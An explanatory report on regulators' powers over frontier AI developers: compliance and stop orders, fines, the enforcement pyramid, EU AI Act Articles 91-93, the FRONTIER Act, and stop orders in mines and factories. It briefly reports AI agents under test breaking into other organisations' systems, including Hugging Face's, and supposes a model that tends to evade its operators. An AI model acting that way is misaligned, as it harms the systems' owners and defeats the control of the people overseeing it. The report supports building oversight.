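# Enforcement powers of regulators over frontier AI: compliance orders, stop orders, fines and public inquiries

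## What enforcement powers are and how they fit together

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and offer them to the public and to other businesses. These companies are called developers, or "providers" in EU law. A regulator is a public body with legal power to supervise developers and act against them. Its enforcement powers allow it to order a developer to correct a fault, order it to halt a model or an activity, fine the developer, or hold an inquiry and publish the findings.

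Governments have long held such powers over aircraft, factories and banks. The case for extending them to AI rests largely on what the models might do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable ones that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk, such as designing new biochemical weapons or evading human control. Under a definition like that, a regulator has to deal with models whose dangers nobody has yet established, and many of the disputes about its powers arise from this.

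### Duty, power and sanction

A duty is something the developer must do, such as test a model for dangerous capabilities before release or report a serious incident. A power is something the regulator may do, such as demand the test records or order the developer to run the tests again. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a duty, usually a fine.

A legislature can create a duty without giving any official the power to step in. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous machines and activities, finds that US state AI statutes oblige companies to report, assess or disclose but confer no power to interrupt a running system. A regulator can also have the power to act when a company is not at fault. A compliance order, which is a binding instruction to correct a breach or reduce a risk by a set date while the activity continues, is not a punishment.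 A stop order, which is a binding instruction to halt an activity until the company meets certain conditions, may rest on a danger that the company could not have foreseen.

The sanction also affects how strict the duty is in practice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why a rule that demands an outcome rarely works as an absolute obligation, even though any failure breaches it. Regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies state or imply that a company which followed it need only correct the failure for the future. Regulators also find it hard to justify a stringent penalty for an isolated failure, because even a good governance system only reduces risk. In practice, the duty becomes something like due diligence, which is a higher standard than reasonable care but well short of an absolute obligation. This is awkward for frontier AI, where many people fear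 an isolated failure.

### One breach, from first report to appeal

An imaginary developer, Larkfield, is subject to an imaginary statute with features common in existing regimes. The statute requires developers to test every model's ability to break into computer systems, using the version they release. Larkfield tests a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, and finds nothing alarming. It then trains the model for another five weeks and releases it without testing it again. An engineer reports this to the regulator.

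At this point the regulator has an allegation. Its staff send an information request, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, asking for the test logs and the training dates. They can decide to do this themselves, and they need a reason to ask but don't need proof. Larkfield can object that the request is too broad, that some of the papers are confidential legal advice, or that two weeks is too short. It cannot refuse by saying it did nothing wrong. Anderljung and colleagues observed that all administrative enforcement depends on adequate information, and they suggested that a regulator might also need site investigations, compulsory audits and accident reports.

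The logs match the engineer's account, so the regulator drafts a finding, which states that Larkfield broke its duty and sets out the evidence. A senior official or a board, preferably not the people who ran the investigation, adopts the finding only after Larkfield has seen the draft and answered it. In its answer, Larkfield can dispute both the facts and the law. It might argue that five more weeks of training changed very little, or that a checkpoint from the same training run counts as the released version. Under this statute, the finding is the trigger, the event that must occur before the regulator may use a stronger power.

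The regulator then issues a compliance order. Larkfield must test the released model within thirty days, and until then it must switch off the feature that lets the model run code unattended, though the model can stay on sale. The company can contest the deadline or propose another way to achieve the same result, and the regulator may well accept, since Larkfield knows its own system better than outsiders do.

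Suppose the new tests show that the model can break into practice networks that the checkpoint could not, and Larkfield has no safeguard ready. The regulator orders it to withdraw the model. A sensible statute would require a serious risk for this order, not merely a missed test, and would reserve the decision for the head of the agency or a judge. Larkfield will dispute the evidence. It will probably care just as much about whether the order covers every customer or only those who can connect the model to outside tools, and about the return conditions, which are what it must show before it can sell the model again.

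A fine penalises a past breach, so the danger may be over by the time the regulator sets it. The regulator then has to decide how serious the breach was and what sum would deter other companies. Some statutes let the regulator impose the fine itself, while others require it to ask a court. Larkfield can dispute the amount, argue that it followed guidance, or point to how quickly it fixed the problem.

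A company can also appeal an order. How useful that right is depends on how closely judges will examine technical evidence and whether the order stays in force during the appeal. A stop order that lapses as soon as the company appeals is of little use in an emergency, but keeping it in force through eighteen months of litigation may put an end to the product even if the regulator was wrong.

### Who gives the order, and when

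In Larkfield's case the regulator used an administrative order to halt the model. Such an order takes effect without a judge's approval, and a court reviews it only afterwards. The alternative is an injunction, which a court issues, usually at the request of a regulator or an injured party. Perez shows that US law contains both, and some mixtures. A federal workplace-safety inspector who finds workers in imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to petition a district court. Under the Clean Air Act the environmental regulator may issue its own order, but only where a lawsuit is impracticable and for at most sixty days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needs no outside approval, and its order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 took effect immediately.

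Whether a regulator can issue an order itself or must ask a court for one also affects what it has to prove. A US court applies a four-part test before it grants a preliminary injunction, and the Supreme Court held in 2008 that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. If a model has shown an alarming ability in tests but has hurt nobody, the regulator may be able to prove only that harm is possible. But a judge is also a check on an agency that panics or bends to political pressure. In 2010 a federal court blocked a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had just blown out.

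Powers also differ in whether the regulator can use them before harm or only after it. Anderljung and colleagues contrasted licensing, where a developer needs permission before release, with enforcement by a supervisory authority, which penalises non-compliance "after the fact". Here "after the fact" means after the breach, which may come long before any injury, so the usual vocabulary can obscure the difference. Larkfield's regulator acted after the release and the breach, but before the model had hurt anyone.

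In practice, as Perez notes, courts and agencies issue stop orders mostly after an incident. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that enforcing the law after the event should remain the primary means of policing illegal conduct that AI makes possible. This is persuasive for fraud, where the law already forbids the act and the police can look for an offender, but much less so for a developer's failure to secure a dangerous model, since no later penalty can retrieve a copy that has escaped.

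### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator with several powers needs a way to decide which to use first. The best-known answer is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls their model arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement of recent years.

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's options as a pyramid. In their example, the layers from base to tip are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence and permanent revocation. The width of each layer represents how often the regulator uses it. The regulator moves up when a company will not respond, and back down when the company corrects its conduct.

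Some managers obey the law because it is the law, some obey only when it is profitable, and most have a mixture of both motives. A regulator that punishes first will offend managers who are willing to comply and spend its budget on litigation, while one that only persuades will fail to get companies that care only about cost to comply. Regulators seldom know in advance which kind they are dealing with, so it is useful to start gently and be ready to escalate, an approach that suits both.

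A regulator's mild measures work only if it can credibly threaten severe ones. Braithwaite (2007) argues in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* that most taxpayers comply with persuasion and education because they know the authority has coercive power and can use it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies the same logic to frontier AI and concludes that a warning has little force if its recipients know that an order will never follow.

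A severe power is not always a credible one, however. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed to agencies whose only effective sanction was withdrawing a licence, which for a broadcasting regulator meant taking a television station off the air. That was politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences, so the threat was weak. An AI regulator that could only shut down a model would have much the same problem if millions of people relied on that model, so it also needs the less severe powers in the middle of the pyramid.

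The evidence for this theory is only suggestive. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier sorted ninety-six Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law, and found a cluster, including the central bank, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's online summary of the theory, cites later studies in its favour, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence, but he is not a neutral judge of his own theory.

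The main objection to using the pyramid for frontier AI is that a regulator may not have time to escalate. The pyramid suits relationships that last for years, like that between a nursing home and its inspector, and Ayres and Braithwaite themselves conceded that persuasion fails with a determined profit-maximiser whom the regulator meets only once. After a catastrophic breach, the regulator may have no second chance to deal with the company, whatever the company's character. Perez considers courts and agencies least equipped of all for a catastrophic harm that unfolds faster than they can act. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later, and until then a regulator would not have known which company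 to address.

The reply is that a regulator may start at any rung of the ladder, though readers of the theory disagree about whether it allows this. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes enforcement under the model as always beginning at the bottom. Braithwaite, however, writes of a "presumption" in favour of the lower strategies until they fail, and an emergency can override a presumption. Aviation regulators do start at the top when they think they must. For example, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before any finding of cause.

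The reply seems right, but only if the statute lets the regulator start with a stop order. It cannot do so where a company must first have disobeyed a compliance order. The power to stop needs its own trigger, based on risk rather than past disobedience. The regulator must also know enough to use the power, and much of that knowledge comes from ordinary, fairly friendly contact at the base of the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite noticed that staff tell an approachable inspector things they would keep from a hostile one.

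### The 2023 proposal for a supervisory authority

Anderljung and colleagues brought many of these regulatory tools into the AI debate in 2023. Their paper listed contributors from universities, research institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim. They wanted processes for writing safety standards, reporting rules that would let government see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. One option for securing compliance was a supervisory authority, and they left open whether it should be a new agency or an existing one.

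The authority could fine developers and publish its decisions against them by name, as financial supervisors do in cases of market abuse. In egregious cases it could shut a company out of the market. The paper's example was a developer that repeatedly released models that greatly helped cybercriminals, caused billions of dollars of damage and ignored repeated explicit instructions from the regulator. This scheme is close to the pyramid and has the same weakness, since the strongest sanction comes into play after a company has already defied the weaker ones.

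Partly for that reason, the paper also discussed licences for releasing a frontier model, and perhaps for developing one, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use their models internally first. It favoured reserving licensing for the highest-risk activities and suggested that a licence requirement might be too burdensome for the systems of 2023. It also warned that premature rules could become fixed while the science was still immature, and that a regulator with too few experts risks capture, which means coming to serve the industry it supervises.

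One of their premises was that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. That has since changed. By Perez's account, Anthropic released its most capable model to the public in June 2026 only with filters that sent requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

### Who holds which powers in December 2026

In the European Union, only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, acting through its AI Office (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the developers of these models, issue orders to them and fine them. National authorities supervise most AI systems, as distinct from the models underlying them. Their market surveillance bodies can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. In March 2026, however,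 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. A scientific panel advises the AI Office but has no enforcement powers.

The United States has no federal statute that sets out who may halt a frontier model, and an executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Agencies have used older powers instead. Perez describes how the Commerce Department's use of export controls that month led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and how the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, made a company delete models it had built from improperly collected photographs. The government's AI testing centre works with developers under voluntary agreements.

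Congress is considering further AI regulation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November and that one of them, Representative Lori Trahan, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, to widen incident reporting and add audits. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has asked for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

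Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez reviewed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping AI systems in seven. None of the seven fully specifies when a halted system may start again.

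## Information requests and compliance orders

A regulator spends most of its time finding out what a developer has done and getting it to fix whatever is wrong. The EU's AI Act contains some of the most detailed powers for doing both. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission may obtain documents, examine a model and require changes. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers as designed to escalate in sequence.

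These powers support two lists of duties, which Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

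### From documents to the model itself

Article 91 allows the Commission to ask for the documentation that a provider must already keep, and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach before it asks, so it can use the power for routine supervision. It can also act on complaints that companies building products on someone else's model make to the AI Office under Article 89, or on reports to the AI Office's whistleblower channel.

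Christoph puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request at 1 percent of worldwide turnover, while the Mondaq briefing puts it at 3 percent. The briefing's figure matches Article 101 of the Act as adopted in 2024, which sets a single ceiling for all violations by these providers.

Documents are limited as evidence because the provider wrote them, so Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It may do so when the documents do not settle whether the provider complies. It may also investigate a systemic risk this way, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, even if nobody has alleged a breach. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests and can request access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, or by other technical means, including source code.

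To find out what a model can do by itself, the AI Office needs access to a version without filters. A tester who uses the customer API sees the model and its filters working together. If the system refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the request. The risks in these two cases are very different, because a thief who copies the model can run it without the filters. The phrase "other technical means" seems broad enough to cover access to an unfiltered version, though a provider might well contest that.

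Before taking any of these formal steps, the AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. Before an evaluation, for example, it can ask about internal testing and safeguards. The provider has no right to insist on a dialogue.

### Whether a "request" under Article 93 is an order

Under Article 93, the European Commission may "request" that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, implement measures to mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict or withdraw the model, according to the consolidated text on its *Article 93* page.

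That list omits Article 55, which sets out the safety duties. The Commission can therefore use Article 93(1)(a) to demand compliance on paperwork, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative (Article 54), but not on safety. Larkfield, the imaginary developer that released a model without testing the final version, would have broken a safety duty, but the Commission could not use Article 93(1)(a) to make it run the test. The Commission could request mitigation under Article 93(1)(b), but only after an Article 92 evaluation had raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Christoph's summary, that the AI Office can require a provider to comply with its obligations, is therefore slightly too broad.

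This drafting is defensible because officials should have technical evidence before they dictate changes to a frontier model. But ordering a company to run a test it skipped is about the least burdensome correction possible, and it should not require proof of serious risk. The Commission can work around the problem by using Article 91 to request test results it knows don't exist, testing the model itself, or beginning proceedings to fine the original breach. All of these put pressure on Larkfield, but none lets the Commission simply order it to run the test by a certain date.

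A request under Article 93 looks like an order, even though the word "request" suggests that a provider may decline. Under Article 101, failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 is itself a ground for a fine, even if the provider has broken no other rule. Since *IBM v Commission* (1981), the EU's courts have also decided whether a company can challenge a measure by asking whether it changes the company's legal position, whatever the measure is called, and an Article 93 request appears to do so.

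This order is weaker than most, though, because the Commission can't carry out the measure itself if the provider refuses. It can only begin fining proceedings, in which it must show that the refusal was intentional or negligent, send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The provider can argue in its reply that the measure was not "necessary and appropriate", as Article 93 requires it to be. Most companies will comply well before then, but a company that expects to earn more from the delay than it would lose to the fine may not.

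Under Article 93(3), if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding "by decision" and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the law. It is slightly odd that the only corrective measures Article 93 expressly describes as binding are those the provider proposed. Article 101, as adopted, lists failure to comply with a requested measure as grounds for sanctions but does not mention breach of a commitment, so the Commission would have to argue that such a breach counts as failure to comply, or reopen the case.

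### The first requests, August to October 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. The Mondaq briefing gives 29 August. The Commission's account supports the earlier date. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that it had first used the powers "this week", and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* was online by 26 August. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post from that weekend.

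One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and how they monitor models already on the market. According to the Mondaq briefing, a second set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives "more than thirty" as the total for both sets. The Commission has not published the list of companies, so outsiders cannot check which count is right.

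Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, though it may not give a misleading answer, and only a request by formal decision compels a reply. The Mondaq briefing describes the same distinction in the AI Act's rules for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not for models. Under Article 91, a model provider must supply what the Commission asks for, but a reluctant company could still cite the title to argue that it need not reply. The title doesn't seem to have mattered much in practice. On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and had also written to Chinese companies. Nobody outside the Commission knows how complete the replies are.

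In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about particular incidents, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site. In July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models under test had broken into the systems of three organisations. On 1 September a Commission spokesman would say only that the Commission was "in close contact" with both companies. Virkkunen, who had convened the scientific panel on 9 October, confirmed the inquiry at a summit in Dublin. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still under test, and that dispute could lead to the first court case.

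The Commission's August requests are better seen as the step before an investigation, as Boursorama describes them, although Punto Informatico calls them an investigation. The Commission had asked questions, which did not amount to a finding that anyone had broken the law.

### What a compliance order should contain

Article 93 leaves the contents of a correction request almost entirely open. Since 1974, British workplace-safety law has specified what such a request must contain. Under section 21 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, an inspector who believes that a company is breaking the law, or has broken it and will probably do so again, may serve an improvement notice. The inspector must name the legal provision, give reasons for believing the company has breached it, and set a deadline for remedying the breach. No judge has to approve the notice. The company has 21 days to appeal to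 a tribunal, and the deadline can't fall within that period. An appeal suspends the notice until the tribunal decides. A company that ignores a notice commits a crime, even if no one has been hurt.

The inspector may add directions about how to fix the problem, or offer a choice of methods, but doesn't have to. That flexibility suits AI developers, who know their own systems best. But if the inspector leaves the method open, the order has to describe the required result precisely, which can be difficult when the order concerns a model.

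Suppose the regulator orders Larkfield to make its model refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and defines success as refusing 99 out of 100. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, and software can make 300 attempts in minutes. A better order would require the model to withstand persistent attackers, for example by requiring that a skilled team given two weeks fails to obtain a working attack. The regulator would also have to keep its test questions secret, because otherwise Larkfield could train the model to pass that particular test.

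The regulator should describe the breach with similar care. A phrase like "inadequate testing" would lead to months of argument, so the order should name the duty, the model version, the release date and the test that Larkfield left out. Because a developer can have several versions of a model in use at once, the order must also state which versions it covers and whether it applies to their successors.

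An inspector who gives a factory two months to fit a guard on a machine has decided that the risk is tolerable for that long, perhaps if the machine runs more slowly. An AI regulator has to make the same judgement and may need to add a temporary restriction, as Larkfield's order did by suspending one feature until the company had finished the test. Copying the British rule on appeals would be a mistake, because an appeal would suspend the whole order, including the restriction.

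Section 21 doesn't require proof of completion, and a factory hardly needs such a rule because the inspector can go back and look at the guard. An inspector can't confirm a change to a model by looking at it, so the order should specify what evidence the developer must deliver, who runs the final test and on which version. The developer can also supply a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor inside the company can use the hash to check that the version on sale is the one that passed. A hash of the model alone won't show whether someone has loosened the filters around it, so those need a separate check.

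### Korea's orders and the FTC's deletion orders

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the government a more direct power to correct violations than Europe's AI Act does. If the science ministry investigates a company and finds a violation, it may order the company to stop or correct it. This power covers the safety duties for the largest models as well as the rules on labelling AI output. But the maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer would have more reason to comply with a European "request", because it is backed by a large fine.

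The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a harsher remedy against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained facial-recognition software on its customers' pictures after misleading them about how it used the technology. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from those pictures, and it had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The order meets most of the requirements above, since it identifies the breach and the remedy, sets a deadline and specifies what counts as proof. It also deprives the company of what it gained by breaking the rules, which a fine may not do.

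A deletion order would be hard to use against a frontier developer. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking a promise to customers, and having a dangerous capability isn't that kind of practice. Everalbum agreed to its order, but a company that refuses to settle is entitled to a hearing and an appeal, which can take years. A frontier model also learns from an enormous mixture of data, and developers have no dependable way to remove the influence of one small part without training again. The order would therefore mean deleting the whole model, which may have cost billions. The developer would know that a regulator would hesitate to do that over a few thousand pictures.

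### Correction powers in the American bills

The main federal bill on frontier AI is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors include Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license private assessors, called independent verification organisations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one.

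The assessor reports at least every six months and recommends corrective actions. The developer then has fourteen days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The assessor has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must send this opinion to the Commerce Department, with a summary of the assessment's key findings, within thirty days of receiving the report. If the assessor later finds that something in that submission is no longer accurate, it must report this within a week. Commerce can also order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the developer has made the corrections. The developer must publish a redacted copy of each assessment, including its recommendations.

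The bill does not clearly require developers to do what the assessor recommends. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) summarises the penalty as up to $1 million per violation per day, but the violations include failures to hire the assessor, give it access or answer its reports. A developer that lied about its corrections would be liable, but one that truthfully explained why it was rejecting them probably would not. The drafters evidently foresaw such refusals, because an assessor can keep its licence despite a model's failure if it recommended adequate corrections and the developer didn't make them. A stray reference to "corrective action obligations" might help the government argue for a wider duty, but it is weak support for such an important power.

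The government can act indirectly through the courts. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the Attorney General can ask a judge for an injunction to enforce that duty. If Larkfield's framework promised a test of every released version, a court could order the test. The government's power would depend on what Larkfield had promised, though Commerce sets minimum requirements for all frameworks.

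The bill's emergency orders come closest to an improvement notice. The Secretary of Commerce must describe the conduct that creates the risk, set a timetable, state the criteria for lifting the order and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. An order may also allow a model to run only with specified safeguards, and it automatically covers modified versions of the same model. These orders are well designed, but they are available only when there is an imminent risk of catastrophe, so a missed test would almost never justify one. Catastrophe here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

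*Congress Moves at Tech Pace: The FRONTIER Act*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that the bill would give the government a lot of information but let it act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers would have to report within 72 hours involve no actual harm, so Commerce would learn about many problems while they were still small. LawAI, a legal research institute, had asked for "somewhat stronger federal authorities" in a forerunner of the bill in June.

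The revision now under way would not obviously change this. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add audits and disclosure duties concerning recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. These changes would give the government more information and the states more room to write their own correction powers, but they would not create a federal power to order a correction. The political prospects have shifted since September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

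A Senate bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model before its release. This timing would give the board leverage even without a formal order, because a developer impatient to launch would want to fix faults quickly. European evaluators will often see a model only after it has customers, when any correction disrupts those customers. But even access before release can come too late, because models can do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act at least extends its assessments to developers' internal use of their models.

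### The case for dialogue first, and its costs

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. It expected little to change in August 2026, except that the dialogues might intensify.

Dialogue has advantages. The rules are new, and a provider may not know what counts as an adequate evaluation until it has talked to the people who will judge it. In a meeting, engineers will explain a half-finished safeguard that their lawyers would remove from a formal reply. Christoph adds that the AI Office could get results without years of litigation if it obtained binding commitments early and openly. He also warns that if dialogues end in vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office is unwilling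 to confront them.

The year before August 2026 provides some evidence of how well dialogue works. The duties already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them and had to rely on dialogue. Most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, and the AI Office received information from providers and discussed how to improve their risk assessments. According to Mondaq, more than 30 other companies neither published their training-data summaries nor joined the talks. Dialogue worked with the companies that took part, but this was not a fair test of dialogue backed by fines, which the Commission could not yet impose. A better test will be how many of the absent companies publish their summaries now that they have received a formal letter.

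The delay is easier to see. About three months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the formal questions to OpenAI about it. The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first few weeks, and OpenAI may have answered everything informally in the meantime, but outsiders cannot know. Formal proceedings are also slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers and took two years to reach a fine. Christoph believes that opening such cases made other platforms take the law more seriously, which is plausible, though he offers no measurements. If he is right, a formal step can have an effect long before any penalty, and the AI Office forgoes that effect while it relies on informal talks.

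Talking first is a sensible default for a missing document or an unclear test, provided that the talks have an end date and the AI Office sends a formal request when that date passes. For a serious incident, the AI Office should send the formal request at once and hold talks alongside it. Article 93 sets no limit on how long a structured dialogue may last, so the FRONTIER Act's timetable would be a good model, with fourteen days for the developer's answer and seven for an expert opinion on it.

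## How stop orders work in aviation, factories, mines and drilling

When a danger is too urgent for a compliance order with a deadline, the regulator has to halt the activity first and resolve any dispute afterwards. Other industries have had laws for this for decades. Each law has to specify who may order the halt, what evidence that person needs, how quickly the order takes effect, how to shut the activity down safely and what the company must show before it can restart.

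Officials who can halt a factory or an airline fleet may fail to stop it when they should, or stop it without good reason. Even an escalator's stop button carries both risks. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and became trapped in the steps. For more than twenty minutes people walked past without pressing the stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button for no reason can also injure riders. Officials usually have less information than the people beside the escalator had.

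### Who may order a halt, and on what evidence

In Britain, a single inspector can order dangerous work to stop. Section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets an inspector serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls an activity if the inspector is "of the opinion" that it involves a risk of serious personal injury. The inspector can do this before the activity starts, and even if the company has broken no rule. The notice must state what creates the risk. If the inspector also thinks the company is breaking the law, the notice must state which provision and why. It takes effect immediately if the inspector so declares, and disobeying it is a crime.

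US mine inspectors have a similar power, but they need evidence of a more urgent danger. Under the federal mine-safety law, in govinfo's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, an inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must determine how far it extends and order everyone out of that area. The law defines imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. British inspectors, by contrast, can choose whether to stop a dangerous activity.

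The mine law also covers dangers that are still developing and that nobody knows how to fix. An inspector notifies the operator and the Secretary of Labor after finding that conditions are not yet an imminent danger, that existing technology cannot effectively correct them, and that nobody can give reasonable assurance that they will stay safe if mining continues. The Secretary investigates, offers a public hearing, and either cancels the notice or closes the area. Some frontier models could fit this description, and a power limited to imminent danger would not cover them. For example, a model might show a tendency to evade its operators that no known training method reliably removes, though nobody could say that harm was imminent.

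In other US workplaces, only a court can order work to stop, although inspectors look for nearly the same kind of danger. Under the law reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, the inspector warns the workers and the employer and recommends that the Secretary of Labor seek an order. A judge can then issue a temporary order without first hearing from the employer, but such an order can last no more than five days. If the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to seek an order, workers at risk can ask a court to compel it.

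The Clean Air Act, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, combines the two approaches. When pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may ask a court to stop it. If a lawsuit cannot practicably protect people in time, the EPA may issue its own 60-day order. Before doing either, it must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm that its information is accurate. If it sues within the 60 days, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

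Congress has become more comfortable with this power. Before 1990, the EPA's own orders expired after 24 hours unless the agency sued. But the EPA has rarely used the power. *Part 1* of Adashek's history of the provision found sixteen uses between 1971 and 2023, several of them lawsuits rather than orders. One of the most drastic uses came in 2021, when the EPA halted the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands after its flares failed and oil droplets fell on the surrounding community.

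This combination would suit frontier AI better than the workplace rule. A regulator could act within hours on an alarming test result, but would soon have to defend a longer halt before a judge. The right period is less clear. Sixty days is a long time for businesses that depend on a model, but it may be too short for a small agency to find out why the model behaved as it did.

### What happens to the order during an appeal

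Under Section 24 of the same British Act, an appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice but not a prohibition notice, which stays in force unless the company persuades the employment tribunal to suspend it. The company therefore bears the cost of the halt while it tries to prove the inspector wrong.

The UK Supreme Court case *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) shows how a stop order can be overturned on appeal. In April 2013, inspectors visiting a North Sea installation concluded that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe. One of them tested a panel by hitting it with a fire axe. They served a prohibition notice, and Chevron appealed in May. In July it removed the metal for testing, and an expert report the following March found that every piece met the British strength standard except the panel the inspector had hit. The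 tribunal accepted that there had been no risk of serious injury and cancelled the notice.

The inspector argued that the tribunal should have considered only what he knew, or could reasonably have known, at the time. The Court of Appeal in England had accepted this argument in another case, reasoning that an inspector can be right to act on a danger that later turns out not to exist. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the tribunal could consider evidence that appeared later because the appeal was against the notice, not the inspector's judgement. The judges added that cancelling a notice was no criticism of the inspector, and that inspectors might feel freer to act if they knew an appeal could correct their mistakes.

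That reasoning applies well to AI, where tests in the weeks after a halt may explain the result that caused it. But it would be a mistake to copy another British rule, which bars inspectors from withdrawing a notice that has taken immediate effect. Even a company with completely convincing evidence has to appeal. A US mine inspector can lift or change a withdrawal order directly.

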